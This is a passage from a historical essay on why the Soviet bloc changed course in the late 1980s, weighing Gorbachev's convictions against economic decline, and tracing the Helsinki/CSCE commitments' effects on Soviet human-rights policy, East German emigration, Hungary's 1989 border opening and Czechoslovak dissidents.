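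Brown's method has a weakness, though. He infers what the rivals would have done from what they believed, but one could not have predicted what Gorbachev did from his recorded beliefs in March 1985 either. Brown himself says that Gorbachev had no idea how far reform would go, and that he changed in office from a communist reformer into something close to a social democrat. One of the others might have changed too. That is hard to imagine of Grishin, but ruling it out depends on judging temperament and openness to new ideas, which are harder to document than opinions.

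### Where the new thinking came from

Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that economic decline explains how new thinking became policy better than it explains where that thinking came from. English (2000) tries to explain its origins in *Russia and the Idea of the West*. He interviewed nearly 400 Soviet intellectuals and policymakers, including Gorbachev, and worked in the Foreign Ministry's archives and the restricted collections of the foreign-policy institutes. He traces a "Westernizing" outlook from the years after Stalin's death in 1953, through a group of liberals in the late 1960s and the 1970s, to the advisers who encouraged Gorbachev's most radical reforms.

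If English has the dates right, economic decline cannot have created this outlook, because the outlook began to form while the Soviet economy was still growing fast. But its supporters had little influence over foreign policy for about thirty years. English's history therefore supports Brown's view that the ideas could not shape policy without a general secretary who wanted them. It is also compatible with Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, since the failing economy gave people who had never liked the ideas a reason to listen. Some of English's witnesses had a motive, after 1991, to remember themselves as early liberals, but he conducted so many interviews that they are unlikely to have invented the whole movement.

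Foreign travel helped change some minds. According to Brown in the British Academy's *Explaining the Fall of European Communism in 1989*, Gorbachev made short visits to Western Europe in the 1970s and believed what he saw there over Soviet propaganda. Yakovlev spent ten years as ambassador to Canada and came home in 1983 far more critical of the Soviet system. Gromyko also travelled widely, but it made no visible difference to him. Yakovlev ranked about 500th in the Soviet hierarchy when Gorbachev took office, and Gorbachev had promoted him into the top five by June 1987. Gorbachev replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, a novice in foreign affairs, within four months of taking office, and replaced the rest of the senior foreign-policy team within a year.

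These men shared the idea that no country could make itself safe by frightening its rivals. In History News Network's *Interview With Historian Archie Brown*, Brown also stresses "all-human values", which Gorbachev placed above the interests of any class or nation. This was a major break with Soviet doctrine, which treated relations between states as part of a struggle between classes, so losing an ally to non-communists was a defeat for socialism everywhere. A leader who no longer believed this could regard an election in Poland as the Poles' business.

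### The General Staff's plan to abolish nuclear weapons

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. It was the most radical proposal of his first year. Savranskaya and Blanton trace it to the Soviet General Staff, not the new thinkers, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. The General Staff's chief, Marshal Akhromeev, had a small group of officers draft the plan in secret in the spring and summer of 1985, with help from the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. They held it back until after Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva, then took it to him while he was on holiday in Crimea.

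The plan had three stages. The superpowers would first halve their long-range nuclear weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and from 1995 all five countries would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons.

Akhromeev had military reasons for wanting this. Warsaw Pact plans called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 had found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Without nuclear weapons, the Soviet advantage in tanks and men would count again, and the Pershing missiles would be gone. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would at least make good propaganda. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms-control expert, later said that Akhromeev had planned to make full use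 of the conventional advantage if the Americans accepted.

So the first major initiative of the new thinking came from officers who mostly did not share that thinking. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev later dismissed the initiative as military propaganda, but at the time he wrote in his diary that Gorbachev really had decided to end the arms race. Gorbachev saw no risk in this, Chernyaev wrote, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. The General Staff is very unlikely to have shared that belief.

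Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, believes that Gorbachev used the plan, which Soviet officers had supplied, to trap his own military into supporting deep cuts. This may give Gorbachev too much credit for foresight, but he did go well beyond what Marshal Akhromeev intended. At a meeting with George Shultz in April 1987, he agreed to include the SS-23 missile in the talks, and Akhromeev was let in only after they had finished with the subject. Press reports the next day made it look as if Akhromeev had been there throughout. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime", and weeks later Gorbachev used Mathias Rust's flight to get rid of him.

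### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991. Diplomats in Vienna were then negotiating a mandate for talks on conventional forces in Europe. According to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988), Gorbachev said the Soviet cuts would go ahead "unilaterally, without relation to the talks", although his negotiators might soon have asked for concessions in return for them.

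According to an introduction to a National Intelligence Council memorandum on the withdrawals, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have exceeded NATO's after the cuts, and some officials under the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, suspected a scheme to divide the alliance. Other Western officials worried that the offer was too attractive. Documents from the National Security Archive (2018) show senior Italian officials complaining to an American envoy that they would find it hard to maintain defence spending once the public saw less of a Soviet threat.

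Soviet decline explains the troop cuts fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev also used the speech to declare that the freedom to choose a political system was a universal principle without exceptions, as he had already told a party conference that summer. He could have saved the same money without promising this. Brown says that Gorbachev meant the speech as a reversal of Winston Churchill's 1946 speech at Fulton, Missouri, which described an iron curtain across Europe.

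### The refusal to use force in Eastern Europe

When Gorbachev came to power, he was thinking about how to run the Warsaw Pact better and did not intend to lose his allies. The *Transcript of Mikhail Gorbachev’s Conference with CC CPSU Secretaries, March 15, 1985* (1985) records him discussing his meeting with the other Pact leaders four days after his election. He was pleased to have answered the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, firmly, and he wanted a proper system for such meetings.

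By January 1989 Gorbachev knew that he might lose Eastern Europe. He had just repeated to Henry Kissinger and two other retired statesmen that every country was free to choose, when Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo ally, warned him of a coming crisis there. Gorbachev answered that whatever happened, "they will have to decide for themselves how they will live". This account comes from his interpreter's memoirs, so the wording is uncertain, but it fits what Gorbachev did for the rest of the year.

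The Soviet leadership had already ruled out invading Poland in December 1981, but it had spent that whole year pressing the Polish government to crack down on Solidarity with its own forces, and General Jaruzelski did so. In 1989 Gorbachev gave up this second method too, and let the allied parties fall without asking them to shoot. That decision is the best evidence for Brown, because it had no real precedent under Brezhnev, Andropov or Chernenko, and poverty does not explain it, since even a poor country can afford to tell its allies to use their own police.

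Gorbachev was less consistent in avoiding force inside the Soviet Union. Troops acted against civilians in Tbilisi in April 1989 and stormed the television centre in Vilnius in January 1991. Medvedev complains in Kuvaldin's volume that neither the defence minister nor the head of the KGB lost his job over these events, and he blames Gorbachev's idealism about his colleagues. A general horror of bloodshed can't fully explain Gorbachev's restraint in Eastern Europe. He had also stopped thinking that the Soviet Union had a right to decide who governed there.

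### The Moscow invitation

None of these decisions obviously needed the CSCE. If it influenced Gorbachev, the most likely place to find that influence is the third follow-up meeting, which opened in Vienna in November 1986. His government had accepted on-site inspection at Stockholm earlier that year, but that concerned military activities. In his opening speech at Vienna, Shevardnadze invited the CSCE states to a conference in Moscow on human contacts, information, culture and education, subjects on which Soviet diplomats had been on the defensive for more than a decade.

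They submitted the proposal on 10 December, International Human Rights Day. The timing was bad, because news was just breaking that Anatoly Marchenko of the Moscow Helsinki Group had died in prison.

Western governments didn't trust the offer but soon saw that they could use it. Shultz wrote to Reagan that "deeds" mattered most and that Washington should explore the offer while setting conditions. A year later Colin Powell, the national security adviser, recommended delaying an answer for as long as possible, since the Soviets had a reason to keep improving their record while they waited. He recommended saying no if they insisted on an answer.

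During 1987 the Soviet government released political prisoners, settled some disputed family cases, eased emigration and jammed fewer foreign radio stations. The Americans wanted more. Warren Zimmermann, the head of their delegation, said to Congress in August 1988, "Why can't all prisoners of conscience be released?" The West German and French foreign ministers were less patient, and had arrived unannounced in Vienna on 1 July to hurry the negotiators along. Britain and Canada were content to wait.

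Gorbachev removed most of the remaining obstacles in his UN speech. He promised to keep the relaxed emigration policy, join UN and CSCE human-rights monitoring, and end all jamming of foreign broadcasts, a step the NATO states had demanded without success at Madrid. The concluding document of 15 January 1989 provided for human-rights conferences in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991.

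The United States, Britain and Canada did not agree to a meeting in Moscow until a few days before the talks ended, and they set conditions. Zagorski (2006), in *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE*, lists them: freedom for all political prisoners, approval of old applications to emigrate, new laws to make the changes permanent, and access to the meetings for private groups, including Soviet ones. *Advancing the Helsinki Process*, an article from the time, reported that close to 100 prisoner cases were unresolved and that Shultz had warned the Americans might stay away if progress stopped.

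### Conviction, goodwill or a bargain

Gorbachev may have made these concessions because he believed in them, wanted the West to trust him, or wanted something specific in return. These motives are hard to separate in any one decision, but each should have left different evidence.

If Gorbachev acted from conviction, he should have done things that nobody abroad was demanding, and he did. In the summer of 1988 he pushed a plan for contested elections through a party conference, and Soviet citizens voted the following March. The rules were far from fair, but voters could choose between candidates for the first time in 70 years. The United States proposed a CSCE commitment on free elections only near the end of the Paris conference in June 1989, and the Soviet delegation called it unacceptable. Gorbachev was therefore ahead of the CSCE on elections, and his most important political reform can't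 have been a concession made in return for anything at Vienna.

Gorbachev seems to have wanted a freer country well before he wanted foreigners to help judge how free it was. A writer in *The New York Review of Books* noted that the human-rights proposals in his appeals to the UN would have gone far towards making human rights a domestic matter, closed to foreign criticism. Soviet officials showed a similar attitude when the International Helsinki Federation visited Moscow during the Vienna years. According to a participant's account in the same magazine, the official hosts accused the visitors of creating a scandal by bringing along their Soviet affiliates, among them Lev Timofeyev, a writer imprisoned in 1985.

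The wish for goodwill explains much of the rest. In July 1988 Gorbachev told the other Warsaw Pact leaders that avoiding serious conversation about human rights was "a weak spot in us". He seems to have been worried about a diplomatic liability. A case from the spring of 1989 shows the same concern. George Samoilovich had been applying to emigrate since 1972 and needed cancer treatment in Britain. The British embassy took up his case in March under the complaints procedure agreed at Vienna, and the KGB turned him down again. British officials then raised it with Gorbachev himself, shortly before he was due to visit London, and Samoilovich got permission at once. The Soviet authorities still refused to let his wife and son join him.

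The two superpowers handled much of this business directly, outside the CSCE. Adamishin, by then a deputy foreign minister, dealt with Richard Schifter, the American assistant secretary of state for human rights. The publisher's summary of their joint memoir, USIP's *Human Rights, Perestroika, and the End of the Cold War*, credits them with helping to free prisoners, increase Jewish emigration and build the trust that let the Cold War end quickly. Both men were proud of this work and had reason to rate it highly, but Zagorski's account, which draws on a journal he kept at the time, confirms that Schifter's visits had practical effects. In late April 1989 Soviet officials could not agree on how many political prisoners they still held. The Foreign Ministry's human-rights department listed 22, and a KGB man said four, which nobody in the room believed. Schifter then arrived with a list of 50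 names, which the department accepted as accurate.

In Hechenblaikner and Brait's volume, Jonas Kaiser argues that the Warsaw Pact made large concessions on human rights to avoid endangering the mandate for talks on conventional forces, which Gorbachev badly wanted. Oliver Bange has also argued that there was a bargain of this kind. Under the consensus rule, Western delegations could hold up the mandate as they had held up the disarmament conference at Madrid.

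But Western governments wanted the conventional talks too. By American estimates, the Warsaw Pact had about twice NATO's conventional strength in 1987, and once the INF Treaty had removed the medium-range missiles, West Germany in particular was anxious to reduce that advantage. Kaiser himself notes that a trade-off which blocked the talks was against West German interests. A threat from Bonn to walk away would therefore not have been very credible. Gorbachev also announced a cut of half a million troops five weeks before the negotiations ended, without asking for anything in return, which a government saving its concessions for a bargain would not normally do.

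The Moscow conference was a clearer case of exchange, because Gorbachev's government wanted it and the Americans deliberately made it wait. Even here the conditions were flexible. Western delegations attended the conference in 1991 although a camp at Perm still held political prisoners.

My reading of this would be too neat if it assigned each concession to one motive.

Gorbachev's own convictions best explain the direction he took, since he went further at home than anyone at Vienna had asked. Western pressure had more effect on the timing and the details, such as which prisoners went free first and when the radio jamming stopped. The CSCE contributed a list of demands that Soviet leaders had already accepted in principle, and a conference they wanted to host.

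### What Soviet officials did with the Vienna document

The CSCE had more influence after January 1989, when reformers began to use the new document against their own bureaucracy. On 24 January the Politburo called it a "significant result" and recommended that ministries carry it out immediately, without waiting for new laws. A few hours later, Soviet diplomats learned that somebody had cut this recommendation from the statement for the evening television news. Shevardnadze had to intervene to restore it.

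The recommendation proved useful within months. Several Soviet human-rights activists applied to attend events alongside the Paris conference. Soviet law required them to have private invitations, and they refused on principle to pretend that they did. Rudolf Kuznetsov, the Interior Ministry official in charge of travel permits, said that nobody could approve such a trip until the law changed. Foreign Ministry officials cited the Politburo's decision, and after a long argument Kuznetsov agreed not to enforce the law if the Central Committee authorised the trip. It did, but only a few activists reached Paris.

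The Vienna document also set a six-month deadline for reviewing old refusals of permission to leave. Soviet officials met it, reviewing 1,855 cases and approving 1,556 (84 per cent). Emigration rose from 108,000 people in 1988 to 230,000 in 1989. Gorbachev's general policy accounts for much of that increase, but the review of old refusals followed the Vienna text closely.

Changing the law was much harder. The Foreign Ministry's agenda called for more than 50 new laws, and conservative officials in the Central Committee and the KGB delayed the most important ones. The Soviet parliament did not pass the law on leaving the country until May 1991, and delayed it from taking effect until 1993. In April 1989, while Gorbachev and Shevardnadze were in London, the rest of the Politburo approved a new criminal offence of defaming the state, which was much like the old offence of anti-Soviet agitation.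 Zagorski writes that Gorbachev had no choice but to accept it when he returned.

Zagorski concludes that the CSCE influenced Soviet human-rights policy most between 1989 and 1991. By then Gorbachev had announced the troop cuts and renounced the use of force in Eastern Europe, so this influence came too late to explain either decision. The governments of East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had also signed the Vienna document, though they had no wish to reform. Some complained that they had already conceded far too much.

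## What part did the Helsinki commitments play in 1989?

Erich Honecker, the East German party leader, told the Soviet ambassador that his government would sign the Vienna document of January 1989 but would not carry it out. The ambassador later dismissed this as a joke, but Hertle, in *Der KSZE-Folgeprozeß in Wien*, is sure that Honecker meant it. By the end of the year Honecker had lost office and the Berlin Wall was open. Whether the document contributed to these events depends on whether anyone would have acted differently without it. The most likely candidates are the East German officials who handled applications to leave, the Hungarian ministers who let East Germans cross into Austria, and the negotiators in Warsaw and Prague.

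### East German applications to leave

The Final Act contains no explicit right to emigrate, but in Basket III the governments promised to treat requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". In Principle VII they promised to act in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does include a right to leave one's country. Many East Germans read these passages generously. From 1976 growing numbers cited the Final Act when they applied to leave, according to the commentary in Stasi-Mediathek's *Information über westliche Menschenrechtsgruppen und ihre Kontakte zu DDR-Bürgern*, part of an online collection of Stasi files. GVOON reproduces a 1976-77 analysis in which Stasi investigators studied applicants they had arrested. Those who had protested with placards had mostly appealed to the UN human-rights conventions and to Helsinki.

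At first the appeals failed. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees and Escapees 1961-1990*, 10,274 people left legally in 1975 and 10,058 in 1976. The number fell to 8,041 in 1977, then rose to 8,271 in 1978 and 9,003 in 1979. The Stasi's counts for the 1980s, which leave out pensioners and some family cases, show how demand grew.

| Year | First-time applicants | Given permission | Still waiting at year's end |
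|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 9,800 | 4,400 | 21,500 |
| 1981 | 12,300 | 9,200 | 23,000 |
| 1982 | 13,500 | 7,800 | 24,900 |
| 1983 | 14,800 | 6,700 | 30,400 |
| 1984 | 57,600 | 29,800 | 50,600 |
| 1985 | 27,300 | 17,400 | 53,000 |
| 1986 | 50,600 | 16,000 | 78,600 |
| 1987 | 43,200 | 7,600 | 105,100 |
| 1988 | 42,400 | 25,300 | 113,500 |

The largest jump came in 1984, nine years after Helsinki, when the government let out more than four times as many people as in 1983 and first-time applications almost quadrupled. Annual totals can't show which increase came first. But Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, believed that everyone who left drew relatives, friends and colleagues after them. If he was right, the permits produced many of the new applications. In 1987 he cut permits by more than half, and the queue of applicants passed 100,000.

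The Final Act is unlikely to have made East Germans want to leave. A Stasi report on their motives, also in Stasi-Mediathek, emphasizes the shortage of good cars, furniture, clothes and home electronics. More East Germans were also seeing the West for themselves. According to West German figures, visits on urgent family business rose from 66,000 in 1985 to 1.2 million in 1987. Honecker had relaxed the rules chiefly because he wanted an official visit to Bonn and West German economic help. The Final Act, which he had signed, did give discontented East Germans an argument for applying openly to leave. The UN covenant on civil and political rights, which East Germany had also joined, would have provided nearly as good a legal argument, but no conference met every few years to review whether governments were complying with it.

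### What the Vienna rule changed

In the Vienna document the governments went further and declared everyone free to leave any country, including their own, and to return. Until then, most East Germans who applied to emigrate had no rights. Officials worked from secret instructions, gave no written reasons and did not have to accept an application. A decree of September 1983, the month the Madrid meeting closed, had allowed complaints, but only from the group it covered, which Hertle puts at under 5 per cent of those who wanted to emigrate.

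The East German Politburo anticipated the outcome of the Vienna talks and tried to pre-empt it. In November 1988 it approved a published travel decree that required the police to give written reasons for a refusal and allowed applicants to appeal, eventually to a court. But it told the officials who drafted the decree not to let travel or emigration increase, so they excluded visits to a spouse's relatives. In January 1989 the police refused to accept 41 per cent of applications for family visits, up from 13 per cent a year earlier.

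The government lost support as a result. Its opponents thought the new rights were a sham, and people who had been visiting the West quietly for two years found that they no longer could. They cited the Vienna agreement in arguments with the police. The interior minister reported a tense mood in almost every district, and Honecker agreed to restore visits to in-laws from April. In October the justice ministry concluded that judges reviewing refusals in effect always upheld the refusals.

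The Stasi changed its practices more than the courts changed theirs. On 12 January 1989, while the Vienna meeting was ending, its officers arrested eleven people in Leipzig who had printed leaflets calling for a demonstration. Western delegates criticized East Germany over the case. General Rolf Fister, who ran the Stasi's investigation department, told colleagues afterwards that it had been clear they could not hold the eleven for long. He said that the Vienna document was not domestic law, but that East Germany's standing abroad depended on how well it kept such agreements. Mielke ordered investigators to avoid arrests in politically sensitive cases where they could.

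The Stasi seems to have obeyed the order. Between January and August 1988 it opened 897 criminal investigations against people accused of offences meant to force the state to let them emigrate, such as publicly disparaging it. In the same months of 1989 it opened 145. This drop is the closest any East German figure comes to measuring an effect of the CSCE, because it followed an internal order that gave the Vienna document as the reason, and the men who carried out the order despised that document.

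But repression did not fall everywhere. East Germany arrested almost 4,000 people for preparing or attempting escapes in the first nine months of 1989, nearly 80 per cent more than a year before. On 5 February, three weeks after the Vienna CSCE agreement, border guards in Berlin shot dead Chris Gueffroy, who was 20. The killing caused an outcry, and in April Honecker privately restricted the use of firearms to deserters and cases where lives were in danger. Mielke, with obvious distaste, told his senior officers that these were new times and they had to take account of them.

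By 30 September the government had approved 86,150 applications to emigrate, more than three times the total for 1988, according to Stasi-Mediathek. It had also received 59,725 new ones. It had spent years trying to shrink the queue, but more than 100,000 people were still waiting.

Most of the people who broke the East German system in the summer of 1989 had never applied to leave, which weakens the case for a direct link between the exit applications and the fall of the Wall. More than 15,000 East Germans took refuge in the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw, and over 80 per cent of them had never applied. They went because Hungary had created a way out.

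### The Hungarian decision

Hungary began removing the fence on its Austrian border in May 1989. A 1969 agreement with East Germany still barred it from letting East Germans travel on to a third country without valid papers. The agreement had caused the Hungarian government little trouble until that summer.

Hungary's legal position had changed because of a dispute with another ally, Romania. Thousands of people, many of them ethnic Hungarians, were fleeing Romania, and the Romanian government wanted them back. Hungarian diplomats first tried to settle this with Bucharest. In January 1988 they also tried to persuade the Warsaw Pact to support minority rights as a subject for Basket III, but no other member agreed. According to *Diplomatic way to the 1951 Geneva Convention*, they turned to the UN refugee agency because the bilateral talks failed. Hungary joined the 1951 refugee convention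 in March 1989, and it took effect there in June. Miklós Németh, the prime minister, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that this gave him enough legal ground to refuse the Romanian request. He thought some East Germans had noticed and concluded that Hungary might not send them home either.

By August thousands of East Germans were camping in Hungary. The Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises* (1989) is the fullest early reconstruction of what the ministers did next, and draws on interviews with the officials involved. László Kovács, the deputy foreign minister, discussed the options with his minister, Gyula Horn. They rejected sending the East Germans back at once. Kovács said this "would have been contrary to our human rights concept" and was also technically impossible, because between 1,000 and 2,000 were in Budapest and perhaps 10,000 were elsewhere.

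The lawyers then had to deal with the 1969 agreement. Hungary could cancel it only with six months' notice, which was far too slow, so they proposed suspending it on the ground that conditions had changed since 1969. Kovács did not list the changes, but in those twenty years Hungary had signed the Final Act and the Vienna document and joined the refugee convention. The refugee convention protects people from being sent back to danger but does not cover helping them travel on to a country of their choice. The Vienna rule was closer to the case, since the freedom to leave "any country" covers an East German who wants to leave Hungary. That summer, the Hungarian parliament was revising its travel and emigration laws to match the Vienna document. André Erdős, one of the small group of officials working on the refugees, had spent two years negotiating that document.

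<br>

On 25 August Németh and Horn flew secretly to Bonn. Tóth, in *Egy államjogi fikció sorsa*, attributes the opening of the border to these talks with the West German government. On 31 August Horn went to East Berlin and asked the two German governments to reach an agreement. His hosts wanted Hungary to persuade the refugees to go home. On 7 September the Hungarian government decided to open the border, with no one dissenting according to Kovács, and it told the East German ambassador the next day. The border opened at midnight on 10 September. Within two weeks nearly 20,000 East Germans had reached West Germany, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported.

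Horn's public explanation was more practical than Kovács's. HISTORY's *Hungary allows East Germans refugees to leave* quotes him as saying, "We cannot become a country of refugee camps." Hungary was also heavily in debt and wanted West German goodwill. Bonn granted it large new credits that autumn, though Németh always denied that he had sold the refugees. Németh also had reason to think that Moscow would not punish him. In Budapest Business Journal's *30 Years of Freedom*, he recalls Gorbachev telling him that his hands were "not tied anymore".

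Kovács gave his account within months, when the Hungarian communists had just renamed their party and were about to face a free election, so he had every reason to put human rights before credits. Yet even in his account, the ministers decided what they wanted and then asked the lawyers how to do it. The CSCE commitments probably did not make the Hungarians open the border, but they allowed the government to do so without appearing to break treaties for money. Over several years, they had also helped to produce officials who thought that returning refugees by force was out of the question. With the refugee convention, a friendly Bonn and a permissive Moscow, a Hungarian government might well have made the same decision without the Vienna commitments, though it would have had a harder time explaining it to its allies.

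### Former activists at the table

In Poland the government negotiated with a trade union, Solidarity, and the strikes of 1988 did more to bring them together than anything in the Final Act. The Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989 and produced the partly free election that Solidarity won in June. Some of the people involved had a background in Helsinki activism. Zbigniew Romaszewski, who had helped organise the Polish Helsinki Committee, took part in the talks, won a seat in the new Senate and chaired its human-rights committee. Jacek Kuroń, a founder of the opposition committee KOR, became minister of labour in Tadeusz Mazowiecki's government, formed in September. Mazowiecki was a Catholic editor who had advised Solidarity's strikers in 1980. Jacek Czaputowicz, a former activist in the Polish movement Freedom and Peace, writes in a chapter summarised by Pap that the Final Act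 gave Central European opposition groups legitimacy. That is credible, but Solidarity had gained more of its legitimacy from its ten million members.

Czechoslovakia is the better case for the Helsinki effect. Charter 77 had gathered just under 2,000 signatures in twelve years, in a country of 15 million. On 17 November 1989 the police beat up a student march in Prague. Students and actors went on strike, and on 19 November Václav Havel and other Chartists brought the opposition groups together as Civic Forum. Within a week Civic Forum was negotiating with the prime minister, Ladislav Adamec. Its demands included the resignation of the leaders most closely tied to the 1968 invasion and the release of political prisoners, and it organised a two-hour general strike in support. On 10 December Jiří Dienstbier, a former Charter spokesman who had been working as a boiler stoker, became foreign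 minister. On 29 December a parliament still full of communists elected Havel president.

Students, not the Chartists, started this revolution, and without them the Chartists might have gone on collecting signatures. But the Chartists, who ranged politically from ex-communists to Catholics, had worked together for twelve years and were used to making demands in legal language. They were also known abroad, partly through the network of Western campaigners. So when the government needed someone to talk to, the Chartists were available.

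### Kotkin's objection

Sarah Snyder restated her case for the Helsinki network in APuZ's *KSZE* (2025), an issue of a German journal on politics and history.

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks such accounts focus on the wrong people. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution by Jan Gross, he argues that only Poland had an organised opposition of any size, and that no "civil society" elsewhere could have overthrown a regime. In his account, the establishment collapsed, an "uncivil society" of party officials, policemen, managers and propagandists. Its members had borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods and machinery, could not export enough to repay the loans, and no longer believed in the system they were defending. Kotkin compares the end to a bank run. Each person who emigrated or marched showed the next that others had lost confidence too, and no large organisation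 was needed to start it.

The East German record fits his account well. In 1984 Mielke counted about 100 peace circles and 50 environmental groups in a population of nearly 17 million. He had informers in them and knew who led them. The crowds of 1989 came from outside these groups. By early summer the Stasi had noticed that public protests were attracting people it had never watched.

Mass protest can start without an organiser, but those same protests show that a small group can help by exposing government wrongdoing. On 7 May 1989 civil-rights activists organised observers at polling stations across East Germany, attended the counts and showed that the government had falsified the local election results. The protests that drew the unfamiliar faces in June and July were about that fraud.

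Kotkin, then, explains why the establishments fell but says less about what came after. It matters a good deal whether a government that has lost its nerve hands power to someone. Archie Brown, in the British Academy essay, rates Moscow's decisions of 1988 above anything the opposition did, but he too lists opposition associations and individuals such as Havel among the forces that set the pace of change in 1989. A panel the Academy held in October 2009 credited Solidarity's ten years of resistance with setting an example for other East Europeans.

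Among these leaders, Havel's circle owed the CSCE a good deal, but the East German groups had grown mostly out of Protestant churches and the peace movement. At the end of 1983 the Stasi arrested Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe, of the group Women for Peace, and protests in the West forced it to free them after six weeks. Their connections were with the West German Greens. In September 1989 Bohley helped to found New Forum, the largest of the new opposition movements. Attention from abroad had protected her, much as Snyder describes, but it had not come through the CSCE.

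### Albania, Romania and China

Albania's was the only government in Europe to refuse the CSCE outright until the end of the Cold War. Pap's review summarises a study by Mëhill Kaba, who found in newly opened Albanian archives that the leaders stayed out partly on ideological grounds and partly because they understood they could keep control only in isolation. They were right to worry about contact with the outside world, but isolation did not keep them in power. In July 1990 thousands of Albanians forced their way into foreign embassies in Tirana. Student protests in December forced the ruling party to allow rival parties, and it lost power in the election of March 1992.

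Romania signed all the CSCE agreements, but at Vienna its delegation announced that it would not feel bound by the parts it disliked, and nobody could do much about it. By the spring of 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu had also paid off Romania's foreign debt, imposing severe hardship on the population, which left Western governments with little to threaten him with. In December his forces fired on demonstrators in Timișoara and then in Bucharest. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them in the confused fighting after he fled. Romania had no opposition group like Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 to take over, and power went to a National Salvation Front led largely by former communist officials.

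China had made no comparable commitments. Its army killed demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989, and the Communist Party stayed in power. East German leaders publicly approved of the massacre, so they plainly did not think signing the Vienna document obliged them to condemn it. Yet when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the police and troops assembled there let them pass.

The Albanian regime fell without having joined the CSCE, so membership was not necessary for a government to lose power. Signing the Final Act was also not enough to prevent a government from using force, since Ceaușescu had signed it and still had protesters shot. But we cannot tell from these cases whether the commitments made a peaceful ending more likely, because the countries differ in too many other ways. China had no Soviet garrison and no patron in Moscow, its economy was growing fast, and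 its leaders had won their own revolution. Romania had no Soviet troops either, and Ceaușescu ruled it with his family. The cases also influenced one another. Albanians had watched the rest of Eastern Europe on Italian television, and their regime probably would not have fallen when it did if the others had survived. All the Soviet Union's remaining Warsaw Pact allies had signed the Final Act, so there is no non-signatory ally to compare them with.

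A comparison within East Germany is more useful than one between Leipzig and Beijing, because it involves far fewer other differences. East Germany had the same leaders, police and debts in the spring of 1989 as a year earlier, but its investigators opened about a sixth as many cases against would-be emigrants. Other things had also changed during that year, above all in Moscow.

### Removing one cause at a time

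If the Geneva negotiations had failed in 1975, but Gorbachev had still come to power ten years later and refused to use force to hold the Soviet Union's allies, events in Poland would probably have turned out much the same. Solidarity came out of the election of a Polish pope and strikes over prices and wages, and Brown is surely right that it could become legal again only when Moscow had changed. Hungary's reformers had their own reasons to court the West, and their refugee problem began in Romania. East Germans would still have wanted to leave, and West Germany would still have taken them in as citizens. Once the Hungarian border opened, Honecker's government was in serious trouble regardless of what it had signed.

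Without the Helsinki commitments, the losses would have been greatest in Czechoslovakia. Charter 77 drew on the UN covenants as well as the Final Act, so a similar group might still have formed, but with fewer foreign governments asking about its members, it could easily have been smaller and less known. The Czechoslovak party might then have been overthrown by a crowd that had no one to speak for it, as the Romanian party was. In East Germany, more people would have gone to prison in the first half of 1989 for asking to emigrate.

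The years from 1975 to 1985 offer some evidence of what might have happened if the Final Act had remained in place but Grigory Romanov or Viktor Grishin had led the Soviet Union instead of Gorbachev, because conditions were very similar. The monitors went to prison and Solidarity went underground. In exchange for the disarmament conference it wanted, the Soviet Union released a few people and agreed to better rules for divided families. A tired and conservative Soviet leadership might still have refused to invade anyone in 1989, but it is very unlikely to have told its allies' citizens that they were free to choose.

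With Soviet encouragement, the East German security forces could have used their existing war plans against an uprising. At the end of 1988 the Stasi had lists of 2,901 people to arrest and another 10,539 to put in isolation camps if the country mobilised. But Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, understood that he lacked that encouragement. In April 1989 he complained to Leonid Shebarshin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, about the concessions at Vienna, but he was more alarmed that the Soviet leaders no longer seemed determined to hold on to power at any price.

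## What did the military confidence-building measures change?

In Basket I of the Final Act, the 35 governments also promised to warn one another about large military manoeuvres. Eleven years later, at Stockholm, they agreed to admit foreign inspectors to such manoeuvres at 36 hours' notice. Soviet governments had refused such inspections for decades. The historian Kosaka argues in *Overcoming the Second Cold War* that the Stockholm negotiations helped East and West out of the confrontation of the early 1980s. Other specialists think that such measures achieved little for the effort, or that they resulted from an improvement in relations that had other causes.

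### Three weeks' notice

The neutral and non-aligned governments did most to get military measures into the Final Act. *East–West Confidence-Building* (Darilek, 1998) explains that they resented being excluded from the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact had begun in Vienna in 1973, and wanted more from the CSCE than declarations of principle. Neither superpower was keen. *Success or Failure?* (Lachowski and Rotfeld, 2002) says the measures were at first meant mostly to justify the word "security" in the conference's name.

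In theory, advance notice of military exercises makes false alarms less likely. A government that sees 30,000 foreign troops gather unannounced near its border may conclude that an attack is coming and mobilise. It has less reason to panic if it was told about the exercise three weeks earlier. A duty to give notice also makes it harder to frighten a neighbour with a sudden show of force.

The Final Act's only firm confidence-building commitment was to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Governments could decide whether to report smaller manoeuvres or troop movements, and whether to invite observers. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders, so it could exercise an entire army around Moscow without telling anyone. No government had a right to check whether others were complying. Critics also pointed out that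 an aggressor could announce an exercise, invite observers and use the exercise as cover for an attack, in which case the notice would do harm.

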